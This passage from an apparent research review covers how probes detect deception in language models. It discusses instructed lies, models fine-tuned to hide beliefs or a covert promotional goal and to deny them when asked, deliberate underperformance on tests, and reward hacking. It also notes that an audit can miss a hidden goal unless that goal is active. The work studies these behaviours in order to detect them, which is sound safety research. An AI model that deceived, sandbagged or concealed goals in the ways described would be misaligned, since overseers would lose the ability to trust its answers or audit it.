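Language models can also deceive without a planted trigger, for example when a prompt gives them a reason to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using instructions to be honest or dishonest. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they then tested the probes on different kinds of deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

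The original study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code had set the detection threshold using the scores of individual tokens, even though the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole responses, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, which is still far above chance.

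It is also unclear how much of this was strategic deception. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot in an elaborate scenario. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may take the scenario as a request to play a dishonest character, without intending to mislead a real person.

Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They wanted models that lie because of their training and whose beliefs they could check. The hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning and affected other tasks. One model used feminine forms for the user when asked to translate a sentence into French. The table compares detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly,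 so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but the threshold chosen on ordinary text was almost useless. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because the probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce one of the same hidden beliefs. It seems to generalise poorly to that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in performance.

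Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with larger probes and about 163,000 training transcripts. They tested seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five behaviours, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two about gender, and 0.63 on a model that hides its ability at maths. But a much simpler method had a similar median score (0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). It asked the model whether it had lied and compared how likely it was to admit or deny it.

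Their most relevant test used falsehoods that no experimenter had planted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. On 90 such questions, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test was easier because it left out answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly true. The developers may also have trained the models to give the official answers, in which case the falsehoods were planted, though not for the experiment.

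Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. When the prompt said the user was a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaves normally, the probe caught only 2%. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal with free-tier users. An audit may therefore miss a hidden goal unless it tests the model in a situation where the goal is active, much as a defender may need a triggered input to find a backdoor.

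The signal may also appear later in failures nobody planted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on the model's responses. A probe trained and tested on uninstructed deception at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of only 0.604. Anthropic's probe worked almost perfectly at that position. The prompt determines what a backdoored model will do, but whether Luikham's model would deceive may not have been determined until it began to answer. If so, monitoring might detect such deception only as it happens. The experiment covers one model, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

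A defender may also need to know what type of deception to expect, and may not know this when nobody planted the failure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single one improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain depends on choosing probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a defender who knows the type in advance could get much of it.

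### What experiment would help?

To test the artefact objection directly, researchers could plant the same backdoor in several copies of a model, using narrow fine-tuning for some, fine-tuning on data mixed with ordinary text for others, and pretraining for the rest. They would adjust the training until the trigger worked equally often in every copy, then measure how well the same detector picked out triggered inputs. If detection got worse as the training became less narrow, the trace would be at least partly an artefact, while unchanged detection would weaken the objection.

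This would still involve planted backdoors. A more relevant experiment would train models on tasks where misconduct is sometimes rewarded, without showing them examples of it or choosing the trigger. For instance, some coding tasks could have weak tests that a model can pass by cheating. Researchers would first fit a detector on trusted inputs, and only then check the outputs to find where the model had learned to cheat. They would also need equally unusual inputs on which the model behaves honestly, to check that the detector responds to cheating and not just to rare inputs. In 2024, Anthropic described creating settings where deception emerges naturally as a key priority. Part of this work has begun. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that use probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

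Labelling the results would be harder for deception than for cheating on tests. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe, such as whether anyone will check its answer, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If the model is deceiving strategically rather than by reflex, it should stop when deception no longer serves a purpose. Cooney and colleagues point out that, even then, researchers can show that a model is lying only if they have some other way to detect the lie, so a test can include only lies that at least one method already catches.
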